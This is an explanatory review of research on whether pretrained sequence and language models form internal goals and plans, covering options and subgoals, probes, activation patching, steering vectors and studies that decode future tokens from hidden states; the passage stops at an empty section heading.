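# Latent temporal abstractions inside pretrained sequence and video models

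## What an extended action is and how one could be found inside a pretrained model

Temporal abstraction means treating many steps as one unit for prediction, choice or learning. For example, the single decision to make tea leads to filling the kettle, waiting and dozens of small hand movements. A sequence model is a neural network that learns from examples to predict the next element of a sequence, such as the next word of a text, the next action of a robot or the next frame of a video. Its training never specifies any longer unit. But the people and machines that produced the examples mostly had goals that took many steps, and a network that predicts them well may have formed internal representations of those longer units, such as a place an agent is heading for or a word planned for the end of a line of verse. Researchers call these representations latent because they are in the network's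 internal numbers, not in its inputs or outputs.

Most of the vocabulary for extended behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error.

### Options and subgoals

In a simple example, an agent moves up, down, left or right, one square at a time, on a grid with a few walls and five coloured squares: red, blue, green, yellow and purple. Its task is a list of colours, such as red, then blue, then green. It earns a reward of 1 if it steps on those squares in that order and nothing otherwise, and stepping on a wrong colour ends the attempt. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) used a similar seven-by-seven grid with eight colours to test whether a second network could control a pretrained model from inside.

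The standard formal account of an extended action is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined by three parts:

- an initiation set I, the states in which the option may start;
- a policy π, which gives the probability of each single-step action in each state while the option runs;
- a termination condition β, which gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there.

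In the grid, the option "go to red" can start on any square with a clear path to red. Its policy picks moves that shorten the path while going around walls and avoiding the other colours. After each move, the option stops with probability β(s), where s is the new square; otherwise, its policy picks another move. For this option, β is 1 on the red square and 0 on every plain square. Once the option stops, a higher-level policy chooses the next one. A single step upward is also an option, with β equal to 1 everywhere, so in this formalism actions and options differ only in how long they last.

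While an agent is following an option, its position alone does not determine its next move. Two agents on the same square may move in opposite directions if one is heading for red and the other for blue. Sutton and colleagues point out that the move depends on the option in progress, and through it on the whole history since the higher-level policy began choosing options. A sequence model trained to predict the next move from records of agents' paths therefore does better with a good guess about which option is running.

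A subgoal is the intermediate state or result that an extended action aims at. Sutton and colleagues define this formally by assigning a terminal value g(s) to each state s in some set G, and considering only options that always stop on reaching G and never stop elsewhere. For "go to red", G is the set of coloured squares, with g equal to 1 on red and 0 on the other four. An option's value is the reward it collects on the way plus the terminal value where it stops, both discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9 and no other rewards, a square one move from red has a value of 0.9, and a square six moves away has a value of about 0.53. The best policy is the shortest route to red that avoids the other colours, and the agent can learn it without knowing anything about the larger task.

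An option need not have a subgoal. "Keep moving right for five steps" has a policy and a stopping rule, but it aims at no particular square. (Strictly, Sutton and colleagues classify it as semi-Markov, since its stopping rule depends on elapsed time as well as the current state.) A researcher who finds "red" encoded in a model's internal states has found at most a subgoal. To establish that the model has an option, the researcher still has to show that it has a policy for reaching that subgoal and something that marks when the subgoal has been reached.

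### What extended actions do to the search

Suppose the three squares lie ten moves apart, so the whole task takes 30 moves. With four choices at each move, there are 4^30 possible sequences, or about 10^18. An agent that tried a million per second would need about 36,000 years to try them all. If the agent instead has five options, one for each colour, it makes only three choices, and there are 5^3 = 125 possible sequences.

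The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of options, because many move sequences solve the task. A leg of ten moves has at most 252 shortest routes, so up to 16 million of the 10^18 sequences succeed. A random agent's chance of success is still about one in 70 billion at best, against one in 125 for an agent that picks options at random. When the only reward comes at the end, an agent that never succeeds by luck has nothing to learn from. Shorter sequences of decisions also make it easier to assign credit, because after a success there are only three choices to reinforce instead of 30.

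All of this assumes that somebody has supplied five working options that suit the task. In their survey *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) warn that badly matched options can slow learning or rule out the best behaviour. For example, an agent with options only for yellow and purple would search a tiny space that contains no solution. They also warn that discovering options can take more experience and computation than solving the task directly.

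Learning options from scratch by reinforcement learning has often produced degenerate ones. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes two such failures with option-critic, a well-known method that learns each option's policy and stopping rule from the reward. Options can shrink to a single action, or one option can run for the entire task without stopping. Researchers have therefore turned to models already trained on a wide range of purposeful behaviour, which may already contain useful extended actions before they receive any reward.

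### Reading and changing a model's internal states

The network is trained to predict the next step in records of an agent completing many tasks in the grid world. Each record contains the agent's observations and moves. The observations show the walls, the colours and the agent's position, but the records don't list the colours the agent was trying to reach. At every step the network assigns a probability to each possible next move, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the move the agent made. On a square where half the agents are heading for red and go up, and the other half are heading for blue and go down, a network with no estimate of the destination has an average penalty of at least ln 2, about 0.69. A network that has inferred the destination from earlier moves can have a penalty close to zero.

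The network computes hidden states between input and output, one vector for each layer at each position in the sequence. In the grid world, the hidden state after the third layer at step 12 might be a list of 256 numbers that encode where the agent stands, where the walls are and, possibly, which colour it is heading for. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, these vectors form a residual stream. Each layer reads the current vector at its position, computes something from it and adds the result back. If an early layer adds the agent's destination to the stream, later layers can read it and combine it with the position of the walls to produce a move.

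A linear probe tests whether a chosen quantity is present in the hidden states. The researcher freezes the network, labels each step with the true destination and trains a matrix W to predict the destination's colour from the hidden state e, using p(colour | e) = softmax(We), where softmax turns the five scores in We into probabilities. Applied to the grid-world agent, the probe takes the vector at step 12 and returns, say, 90% for red. The researcher uses a single matrix because a larger probe might compute the destination itself from the agent's path, and its accuracy would then reveal little about the network. If agents usually head for the closest coloured square, position alone predicts the destination fairly well, so the researcher also compares the probe's accuracy with a baseline, such as a probe trained on the raw observations or on the hidden states of an untrained network.

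Probes only read hidden states, whereas activation patching changes the computation by replacing a hidden state in one run of the network with the corresponding state from another. For the grid-world agent, a researcher could find two records in which the agent stands on the same square of the same grid but is heading for red in one and blue in the other, insert the hidden state from the red run into the blue run, and see whether the predicted move switches towards red. Most of the work is in matching the two runs. The patch carries over everything in the vector, so if the agent's position also differs between the runs, a switch is only weak evidence that the vector encodes the destination. If the prediction doesn't switch, the vector may still encode the destination, because a transformer can attend to earlier steps that the researcher didn't patch and may recover the old destination from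 them.

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's hidden states to push it towards a behaviour. One common method is to average the hidden states over steps on which the agent was heading for red, subtract the average over all other steps, and add a multiple of the difference to the hidden states during a new run. If this works on the grid-world agent, the model's predicted moves lead to red even when the path so far leads towards blue.

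### Four questions for every result

With these tools, a claim that a pretrained model contains an extended action divides into four questions, which have separate answers.

1. Is the information decodable from the hidden states?
2. Does the model use it to produce its output?
3. Does it cover an extended stretch, with a start and an end?
4. Can a controller exploit it to produce behaviour on demand?

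A probe shows whether information can be decoded from a network's hidden state, but not whether the network uses it. Suppose the agent in the training records ignores colour and always walks to the nearest coloured square it has not yet visited. To predict its moves, a network might locate that square and copy a description of it, including its position and colour, into the residual stream. Later layers would use the position to predict the move, but none would use the colour. A linear probe would still decode "heading for red" with near-perfect accuracy. Patching can reveal that the colour is unused. If we run the network on a second grid, identical except that red and blue have swapped places, and patch the hidden state from one run into the other, the predicted move stays the same.

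A probe or a patch at step 12 tests a representation only at that step, so it can't show that the representation covers an extended stretch. A representation of "go to red" should appear around the time the agent sets off, persist while the individual moves vary, and give way to "go to blue" on arrival. Improved performance isn't enough to show this, because options can help without lasting more than one step. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, trained option-critic in a small grid of four connected rooms, where adding options was known to help, and then forced every option to stop after each step, which removes temporal extension completely. In the version of the task where every move carries a penalty, the expected number of steps to the goal fell from 962.5 to 117.4 as the number of options rose from one to eight. With the forced stops it fell from 963.2 to 122.5, almost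 the same gain. Each option had become stuck on bad moves in many states, and having eight helped because they were rarely all bad in the same state. The exact comparison comes from tabular learning in a small environment, and the neural-network versions gave wide error margins and no consistent effect. Still, the same control can be applied to any claim about extended actions, by removing the duration and checking whether anything is lost.

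The answer to the last question, about control, can differ from the answers to the other three. A steering vector may push a model towards red along a direction that the model's own computation never uses, so successful steering does not show that the model uses that direction. A representation can also be easy to decode at a layer where it is hard to use for control. Kobayashi and colleagues could decode the agent's subgoal from the middle of their network through to its last layer, but control worked best near the middle. This is plausibly because turning a destination into a move takes several layers of computation, and few layers remain near the output. Weaker control in the later layers does not show that the later copies of the subgoal go unused.

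### Structure found and structure added

Suppose a researcher trains a second network to write into the residual stream of a pretrained model, and the agent now walks to red, blue and green on command. The second network may be supplying only the destination, while the pretrained model finds the route. Or the second network may have learned the routes and be writing "left, left, up" into the stream one move at a time, while the pretrained model passes each move on to the output. The agent behaves identically in both cases, but the extended action was already present in the pretrained model only in the first case. In the second, the new training added it.

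Freezing the pretrained model keeps it from changing but doesn't show what the controller, the second network, has learned. Limiting what the controller can contribute gives stronger evidence. If one steering vector, held fixed at every step, takes the agent to red from anywhere on the grid, the pretrained model has to be finding the route, because the right move depends on where the agent stands and a fixed vector can't supply it. A researcher can also attach the same controller to a network of the same size with random weights. If the agent still reaches red, the controller was finding the route itself. Kobayashi and colleagues made another comparison by training the controller and the model together to check whether the same division into subgoals still emerged.

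The same distinction applies to video. In a latent action model, one part infers a code for what changed between two frames, and another predicts the later frame from that code. The training is usually designed to produce these codes. Useful codes from such a model are evidence about what unlabelled video contains, but they are not evidence that a video model trained only to predict frames would have formed the same codes.

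## Theory: why training on the next step could produce goals and plans

The source of a next-step predictor's training data is a reason to expect goals and plans inside it, but the way training works is a reason to doubt that they are there.

### Inferring the goal from the history

In the grid world, every move is evidence about the agent's destination. Suppose agents head for red or blue equally often, and one agent makes five moves, each twice as likely if it is heading for blue as if it is heading for red. By Bayes' rule, each move doubles the odds in favour of blue, so after five moves the odds are 2^5 = 32 to 1, a probability of 32/33, or about 0.97.

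The best prediction of the sixth move averages over the possible destinations g, weighting each by its probability given the history:

p(next move | history) = Σ_g p(next move | square, g) · p(g | history)

Suppose that from the current square, agents heading for blue go left 90% of the time and agents heading for red go left 10% of the time. With the estimate above, the best prediction gives "left" a probability of about 88%, compared with 50% with no estimate of the destination. To reach the lowest possible average penalty, a network has to match the probabilities in this formula.

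*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) develops this argument to explain how language models pick up a task from a few examples in their input. In its model of the data, each document has a latent concept, such as "short biography", that governs which tokens (words or pieces of words) tend to follow which. To continue a document well, the network has to infer its concept. It can do the same with a prompt that lists people and their nationalities. The weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one shrinks as exp(n·r), where n is the number of examples and r, which is negative, is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. In the grid example, with moves in place of examples, r is −ln 2 for "red", so five moves multiply its relative weight by 1/32.

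Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction error becomes optimal as the number of examples in the prompt grows, provided each example carries enough information about the concept to outweigh the error caused by the prompt's unfamiliar form. A prompt is a string of unrelated examples, which looks unlike any training document. They also trained transformers and LSTMs, an older recurrent architecture, on small synthetic datasets built from latent concepts. Both learned from examples in the prompt, and this ability depended on those concepts.

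The proof assumes that the network fits the training distribution exactly, and real language models probably don't. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply prior beliefs for statistical models, cites evidence that language models violate a condition every exact Bayesian learner meets. When the order of the data doesn't matter, such a learner's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after one more observation. A network that violates this condition could still hold a rough estimate of the goal, which may be enough for good prediction.

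A more serious gap for temporal abstraction is that the concept stays fixed for a whole document, while an agent's subgoal changes once the agent reaches it. The ideal predictor has to drop its evidence for "blue" when the agent gets to blue. The argument also constrains only the network's outputs, so a transformer can recompute the destination from all the earlier moves at each step instead of carrying it forward. When red and blue both lie upwards, the next move is the same for either destination, so the best predictor of that move can ignore the destination.

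### A shortcut around planning

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, accept that a next-token predictor can in principle represent any distribution over sequences, but object that training may not find the right one. Training uses teacher forcing, in which the network receives the correct answer up to the current position and predicts only the next token. They argue that the correct prefix can make most tokens so easy to predict that the network never learns to look ahead.

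Bachmann and Nagarajan test networks on finding a path through a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead out from a central start node. Suppose one arm runs 7→3→9→4 and the other 7→5→1→8. The input lists the six edges in random order, then the start node 7 and the goal 4, and the answer is 7, 3, 9, 4. The problem is simple if you work backwards from the goal, because only 9 leads to 4 and only 3 leads to 9. But when the network has to predict 9 in training, its input already contains the correct 3. Only one edge leaves 3, so the network can look up that edge and copy the node it leads to, without using the goal. They call this lookup the "Clever Hans cheat", after a show horse that picked up its answers from its handler.

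The lookup works for every node except the first one after the start. Once the network has learned it, only the error on that first node can still train the network to plan. To predict that node, the network must get the whole backward chain right. A chain with one wrong link scores no better than a guess, so training doesn't reward partial progress. If the network has to choose among C candidate operations for each of l links, there are C^l combinations. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under their assumptions, learning from the first node alone takes time exponential in l.

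The researchers trained small transformers and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a pretrained language model from 2019. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs of a single shape. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path only about 1/d of the time, where d is the number of arms. Given a randomly chosen first node, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal, except on some graphs with many arms. Training on the reversed path, goal first, let even the models trained from scratch solve the task. The networks could therefore represent and learn the backward solution, but teacher forcing in the forward order kept them from finding it.

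This is consistent with the Bayesian argument, because the goal is given in the star graph's input and the model doesn't have to infer it. The hard part is computing a step that the history doesn't reveal. A long history of correct moves makes an agent's destination easier to infer, but it can also let a model predict the next move without planning.

It is less clear how far this failure carries over to ordinary data. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but did not test, that a model trained on novels would learn to write resolutions that follow from the backstory without learning to choose a backstory that sets up the resolution. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) weakened the shortcut by using a tree that branches at every intermediate node, so that the previous node no longer determines the next. Models trained on next-token prediction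 stayed at 50% accuracy on a two-armed star graph however much data they saw, but accuracy on the tree rose with more data and larger models. The star graph seems to be an extreme case, in which a single lookup is enough to predict nearly every node on the path.

### Preparing for later steps

Next-step training can also teach a model to prepare for later predictions, to some extent. Later positions attend to hidden states at earlier positions, so the loss (the average penalty) at later positions depends on those states. The gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, therefore includes a term for making earlier computations more useful for later predictions.

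Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, used this to separate two explanations of why hidden states contain information about later tokens. In "pre-caching", the network computes something irrelevant to the present prediction because it will help later, possibly making the present prediction worse. In "breadcrumbs", the network computes what the present prediction needs, and the result also helps later steps. If red and blue both lie upwards from the current square, the next move is the same for either destination, so working out that the destination is blue is pre-caching. If blue lies to the left and red to the right, the network needs the destination to predict the next move, and later steps can reuse it as a breadcrumb.

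To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models by blocking the gradient from each position's loss to the hidden states of earlier positions. A myopic model can still use the hidden states from earlier positions, but training never adjusts those states for later use. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one.

They first built a task that rewards preparation. At each position n the network receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Its target is

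y_n = z_n · Σ_{i=1..10} sin(10·x_{n−i}) + (1 − z_n) · x_n

The network only has to repeat the current number when the switch is off, but has to add up the sines of the previous ten numbers when it is on. A two-layer transformer can compute each sine as the number arrives and add them up later, or it can try to compute all ten at once. With the switch always on, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.0074, while myopic training reached 1.26, no better than always outputting zero. When the switch was on with probability p = 0.01 at each step, about 90% of the sines were never needed, but the ordinary model still did far better, with a loss divided by p of 0.096 against 1.10. Linear probes found the sine of the current number in the ordinary model's first-layer output, as pre-caching predicts.

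In natural language the effect was much smaller. For a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained from scratch, the loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't attend to earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues then trained a model to make only present predictions while reading the ordinary model's past states. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that preparing for later tokens only slightly worsened the ordinary model's present predictions.

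They then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters up, the myopia gap grew with model size. These models are small by current standards. The myopic versions were trained from ordinary pretrained checkpoints, so they may have retained some preparation for later tokens. The sequences were only 64 tokens long, too short to test preparation over a page of text.

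Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) added a third explanation, circuit sharing, in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it helps at some positions will also appear at positions where it doesn't. "Blue" could be decodable on a square where it is irrelevant because the same weights compute it everywhere. In a model trained on the board game Othello, both pre-caching and circuit sharing contributed to representations of squares that had no bearing on the next legal move.

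Rofin and colleagues found a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training in very small models trained on simple children's stories. That gap is about six times the gap for GPT-2, so it depends on more than model size. Myopic models represented simple syntax about as well as ordinary ones, so pre-caching must have helped with something else.

Rofin and colleagues' result for Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, favours breadcrumbs. They removed many features, one at a time, and measured how much each removal changed later predictions relative to the immediate one. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens a few positions further ahead. Features that mainly affected later predictions contributed less to those maps than features that mainly affected the next token. They read this as strong evidence that look-ahead arises without implicit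 planning. The result suggests that much of the decodable information about the next few tokens is a by-product, but it covers only short distances and is an average across features, so a few features could still carry a plan.

### Objectives that look further ahead

One response is to change the training objective. In multi-token prediction, the network has extra outputs, so it predicts several upcoming tokens from the same hidden state. On the two-armed star graph, Huang and colleagues found that predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100% with half a million training examples. At the start node, the extra output must predict the second node along the path, and it can't look that node up from the first because the first isn't in the input yet. At test time the model used only its ordinary next-token output, so the improvement came from what the shared layers had learned.

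Multi-token training also did better in most settings on the branching tree, so blocking the shortcut was not the whole explanation. On 3-SAT, a puzzle of assigning true or false to variables so that a formula holds, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% with seven predicted tokens. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on a tiny star graph and proved that the extra output gives the first layer its own training signal, whereas next-token training entangles the signals for the two layers. The first layer learns to attend to the goal, and the second finds the node that points to it. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) changes the training data instead of the outputs, by inserting future subgoals into the sequences, and reports that the ability to plan for future tokens improves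 with model capacity.

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a network to make its own next hidden state predictable. A small second network must predict that state from the current hidden state and the next token. Suppose two agents reach the same square by routes that suggest one is heading for red and the other for blue. Both will go up next and then take different paths. A network trained only to predict the next move could give both agents the same hidden state now, since both predictions are "up", and use the earlier routes to distinguish them one step later. The added objective prevents this because the hidden states after the move must differ in order to predict different moves. Since the move is the same for both agents, the difference must already be in their current hidden states. Teoh and colleagues prove that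 at the ideal optimum each hidden state is a belief state, a summary of the history sufficient for predicting the entire future, whereas next-token training alone does not guarantee this.

Predicting the next token and preparing for later ones may also compete for the same hidden state. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding an extra position after every token. The model makes its prediction at the extra position, and later steps can read these positions only for a short window, which leaves the original positions free to store information for later. This lowered the loss by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion. But the extra positions also add computation, and a control with the same amount of computation but no separation came within about 0.02 of that model's loss at every size. Separation therefore seems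 to give a small, steady improvement, and the part of the gain that grows with size seems to come from the extra computation. Most of these comparisons rest on one training run per model.

Finding a plan in a model trained with one of these objectives is weak evidence that next-token training produces plans. This matters for current language models too, since DeepSeek-V3 used multi-token prediction, as Huang and colleagues note.

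### What each argument predicts

If the Bayesian argument holds, a probe for the goal should do little better than its baseline when an agent sets off, improve as the agent makes informative moves, and switch to the next goal after the agent arrives. Moves that are equally likely whether the goal is red or blue should not improve the probe's accuracy. Subgoals can be decoded from Kobayashi and colleagues' navigation model, which fits the general prediction but doesn't by itself show that the probe's confidence follows the evidence in this way.

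Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument predicts that a model trained to predict the next step will fail at early steps that depend on a later one, in data where the later steps are easy to predict from the steps before them. A probe at such an early step should not be able to decode the later one, and training on the same sequences in reverse should remove the failure.

A probe can succeed under pre-caching, breadcrumbs or circuit sharing, so telling them apart requires an intervention. Suppose a probe finds a rhyme word in the hidden state at the start of a line of verse. If the network has pre-cached the word, removing it from that state should change the end of the line but barely affect the prediction of the next word. If the word is a breadcrumb, removing it should also change the prediction of the next word. If it is present only because of circuit sharing, removing it may change nothing.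 The Pythia results suggest that the delayed effect should be easier to find in larger models.

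## Decoding: how much of the coming text hidden states reveal

A language model uses its hidden state at each position to predict the next word. To find out what else the state reveals, researchers try to decode later text from it, using either a small trained probe or the language model itself.

### The next few words

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked how well a single hidden state predicts the next several tokens. They used GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". The model predicts "New" from the hidden state at "in", and that state may also encode "York" and "City".

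In their simplest method, which was linear, they trained a matrix for each layer and distance to map the hidden state at "in" to a later state in the final layer, such as the one from which GPT-J predicts "York". GPT-J's own output layer then turned the result into a word. A variant that mapped the hidden state straight to a score for every token in the vocabulary did about as well.

They also ran GPT-J on a generic prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and replaced the hidden state at the prompt's last token, at one layer, with the state from "in". If GPT-J then predicts "New York City", the transplanted state must have carried information about those words. A hand-written prompt may be a poor way to extract that information, so they also tried replacing the prompt with ten vectors trained to make GPT-J's predictions after the transplant match its original ones.

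The learned prompt worked best, predicting the token two positions ahead with more than 48% accuracy, against 20.1% for a baseline built from word-pair frequencies. Accuracy peaked at layer 14, in the middle of the network, whereas accuracy for the immediate next token peaked at the last layer. At layer 14, the linear maps scored only 24% to 27%, and the hand-written prompts around 20%.

Pal and colleagues suggest that the learned prompt does better because it can use the knowledge stored in GPT-J's later layers. But the model also receives the intervening words. To test for "York" after a transplant, they give it "New", and to test for "City" they give it "New York", whereas the linear maps use only the hidden state at "in". The 48% therefore measures what the hidden state and the intervening word predict together. The extra words may also explain why accuracy falls so slowly with distance.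 On names that span several tokens, it was 44% two tokens ahead, 42% three ahead and 37% four ahead, by which point the model had received three of the four tokens. Running the same prompt and intervening words without the transplanted state would show how much the state adds. The linear maps give a more cautious estimate, and they beat the word-pair baseline by only a few points.

The test text was also easier than average, because Pal and colleagues used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy with the learned prompt was 26% where the model's confidence was below 30%, and 95% where its confidence was above 90%. Much of the text they could decode was probably easy to predict anyway, such as the rest of a common phrase.

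### Attributes of a whole answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained probes on the hidden states at the end of a prompt to predict six attributes of the model's entire answer.

| Attribute of the answer | Sources of prompts | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | UltraChat, AlpacaEval | a number |
| Number of steps in a maths solution | GSM8K, MATH | a number |
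| Animal introduced into a story | TinyStories, ROCStories | one of four animals |
| Option chosen after an explanation | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA | one of five options |
| Whether the chosen option is correct | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge | yes or no |
| Whether the verdict on a claim is right | CREAK, FEVER | yes or no |

They tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, and Dong and colleagues reported the test score for the best combination of model layer and probe size. For the tuned models, the predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the true ones. For the base models the correlations were weaker. On the other four attributes, the probes beat random guessing for both versions. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges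 with Scale*, repeated the animal experiment on one of the same models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and obtained F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7. (F1 combines precision and recall. Random guessing among four equally common animals would score 0.25.)

One objection is that the probe may have learned the task itself. If the hidden state encodes how many quantities a maths problem contains, a probe can learn from its training examples that problems with more quantities take more steps, and so predict the length of a solution the model hasn't begun to work out. Dong and colleagues partly answer this objection. Accuracy stopped improving at modest probe sizes, with at most 128 hidden units and as few as eight for some attributes, so the probes were not doing elaborate computations. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another, though less well, so they had not just memorised quirks of the first. But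 a probe that relied on a simple cue like the number of quantities would pass both tests.

A related objection is that the prompt may make the answer predictable, whether or not the model has prepared it. For example, a story that opens beside a pond is likely to include a duck. Dong and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, so each prompt led to exactly one answer. In principle, any hidden state that distinguishes its prompt from the others therefore contains everything about the answer. The useful comparison is how much more easily a probe can read the answer from the hidden state than from the prompt's wording. Random guessing is too weak a baseline for this, and a better one would be a probe that sees only the prompt's text or the hidden states of a different model reading it.

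Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, and compared these estimates with the probes' predictions. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the true lengths, and most of the tuned models did only slightly better. The researchers conclude that the hidden states encode more about the coming answer than the models can report. However, the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on the true lengths of many answers, while a base model had only a few examples in its prompt.

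Dong and colleagues took some hidden states from the end of the prompt, but to enlarge their dataset they also cut answers off several tokens before the revealing word and took the state at the cut. One of their example answers introduces "a chatty parrot", and a state taken after "chatty" would make the probe's task much easier.

These extra examples also complicate their finding about how the information changes over time. When they applied the probes at successive points in an answer, accuracy started high, dropped in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as a global outline, then local word choice, then a return to the plan. But if most of the cuts fell close to the revealing word, the probes trained mainly on states from the two ends of the answer, which alone would make them do worst in the middle. Either way, the drop is evidence against a representation that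 stays the same from the prompt until the model writes the animal's name.

### The next paragraph

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode a paragraph from a language model's hidden states at the break just before it. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and had it generate up to a million texts containing about ten million paragraphs in total.

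Two methods were used to decode these states. The first copies the states from every layer at a break into a fresh run of the same model with an otherwise empty prompt, and the model then generates up to 128 tokens. This method needs no training, so the results can't come from a probe that learned the task itself. The second trains a linear map from the states to a vector of 1,024 numbers, which a separate network, SONAR, can turn back into text.

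They scored each decoded paragraph by the cosine similarity between its embedding (a vector that represents the meaning of a text) and that of the paragraph the model had originally written. The transplant scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. A model given an empty prompt and no transplant scored 0.20. Given only the first five tokens of the original paragraph, it scored 0.50, so one hidden state at the break revealed about as much as those five tokens. Rewriting the paragraph with the full context scored 0.82.

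Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then graded subject and detail separately. The linear map produced a paragraph in the same or a related field 76% of the time, against 43% for the transplant and 4% for the empty prompt. The transplant did better on detail, matching the original at least moderately well in 15% of cases, against 3% for the linear map. Even rewriting with full context reached only 79%. The linear map therefore recovered mostly the general subject, which is also the easiest thing to guess. Successive paragraphs of a text usually share a subject, so a hidden state that encoded only the subject of the whole text would score well on subject without containing anything specific to the next paragraph.

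Pochinkov and colleagues partly addressed this in a separate test on Google's Gemma-2-9B. They used texts whose first two paragraphs had unrelated subjects, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture, and transplanted the state from each token near the break. The text the model generated from states before the break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph, compared with 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The state at the break must therefore encode which subject comes next, not only the overall topic of the text.

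They conclude that the model plans only a fairly short way ahead and forms its plan for a paragraph when it reaches that paragraph. But the low score before the break is weaker evidence than it looks. A state from the middle of a sentence about blockchain makes the model finish that sentence, so a transplant could miss information about architecture that was already present. In a related test with a similar prompt, the user had asked for both subjects by name, so the model only had to find the second subject in the prompt at the right moment, rather than choose it.

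The results were weaker still for whole documents. Pochinkov and colleagues trained a linear map from the hidden state at the end of the prompt to a four- or five-point outline of the coming text. The decoded outline's subject matched at least moderately 54% of the time, but its details matched at least minimally only 24% of the time. Since the prompt usually gave the title and a list of topics, the model may have encoded little beyond the prompt.

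### Shared information instead of probe accuracy

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, stopped using probes to measure how far ahead a model plans. A probe's accuracy depends on what the hidden state contains, but also on the probe's size, its training data and how hard the target is to predict. Accuracy also doesn't measure the amount of information in a layer. The states at layer 20 are computed entirely from those at layer 10, so as a set they can't contain information that the earlier ones lack. A probe may still do better at layer 20, because the layers in between have put the information into a form that is easier to read.

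They measured mutual information instead, which is the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

The mutual information between A and B is one bit if each takes two equally likely values and A determines B, and zero if they are independent. Raw hidden states have too many dimensions for this calculation, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained a network to compress each block of states into one code from a fixed list, with enough detail to roughly reconstruct the block. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together, where the first code summarised the states over the prefix (the text so far) in every layer except the last, and the second summarised the final-layer state from which the model chose a particular later token.

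Ustaomeroglu and colleagues applied this to small transformers trained from scratch on two artificial tasks, and found that how far ahead the prefix was informative depended on the task. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the prefix shared the most information with the first token the model generated, and about a fifth as much with the token ten positions later. In the other task, the model had to find a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal in a graph given as a shuffled list of edges. With two intermediate nodes on the path, the prefix shared more information with the second than with the first. The researchers suggest that the edges leave less uncertainty about the second node, and compare this to working backwards from the goal. With four intermediate nodes, the shared information stayed fairly high along the whole path. Training the models to predict several tokens at once made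 little consistent difference.

These figures avoid one problem with probes, because the compressing network never sees the later tokens while it learns to summarise the prefix, so it can't learn to predict them. But they share other problems with probes. The network determines which information survives compression, and the results depend on that choice. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore compare values only within a single experiment and don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. Mutual information can also come from a common cause. The model can reread the list of edges at every step, so the prefix and the later states would share information about the graph even if the model worked out each node only on reaching it.

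Their second experiment is harder to explain this way. Each graph contained two correct paths and one incorrect path, which shared no intermediate nodes. On graphs where the model found one of the correct paths, they measured how much information the prefix shared with each of the other two paths. With ordinary next-token training, the prefix shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct path as with the incorrect one on short paths, where the model solved 92% of graphs, and 1.45 times as much on long paths, where it solved 60%. All three paths appear in the list of edges, so storing the list would not obviously favour the correct ones. The model seems to have partly separated the correct paths from the incorrect one before it wrote its first node. But the models were trained on one narrow task, and the result doesn't show that they used the information about the correct path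 they didn't write.

### Whether decodable information amounts to a plan

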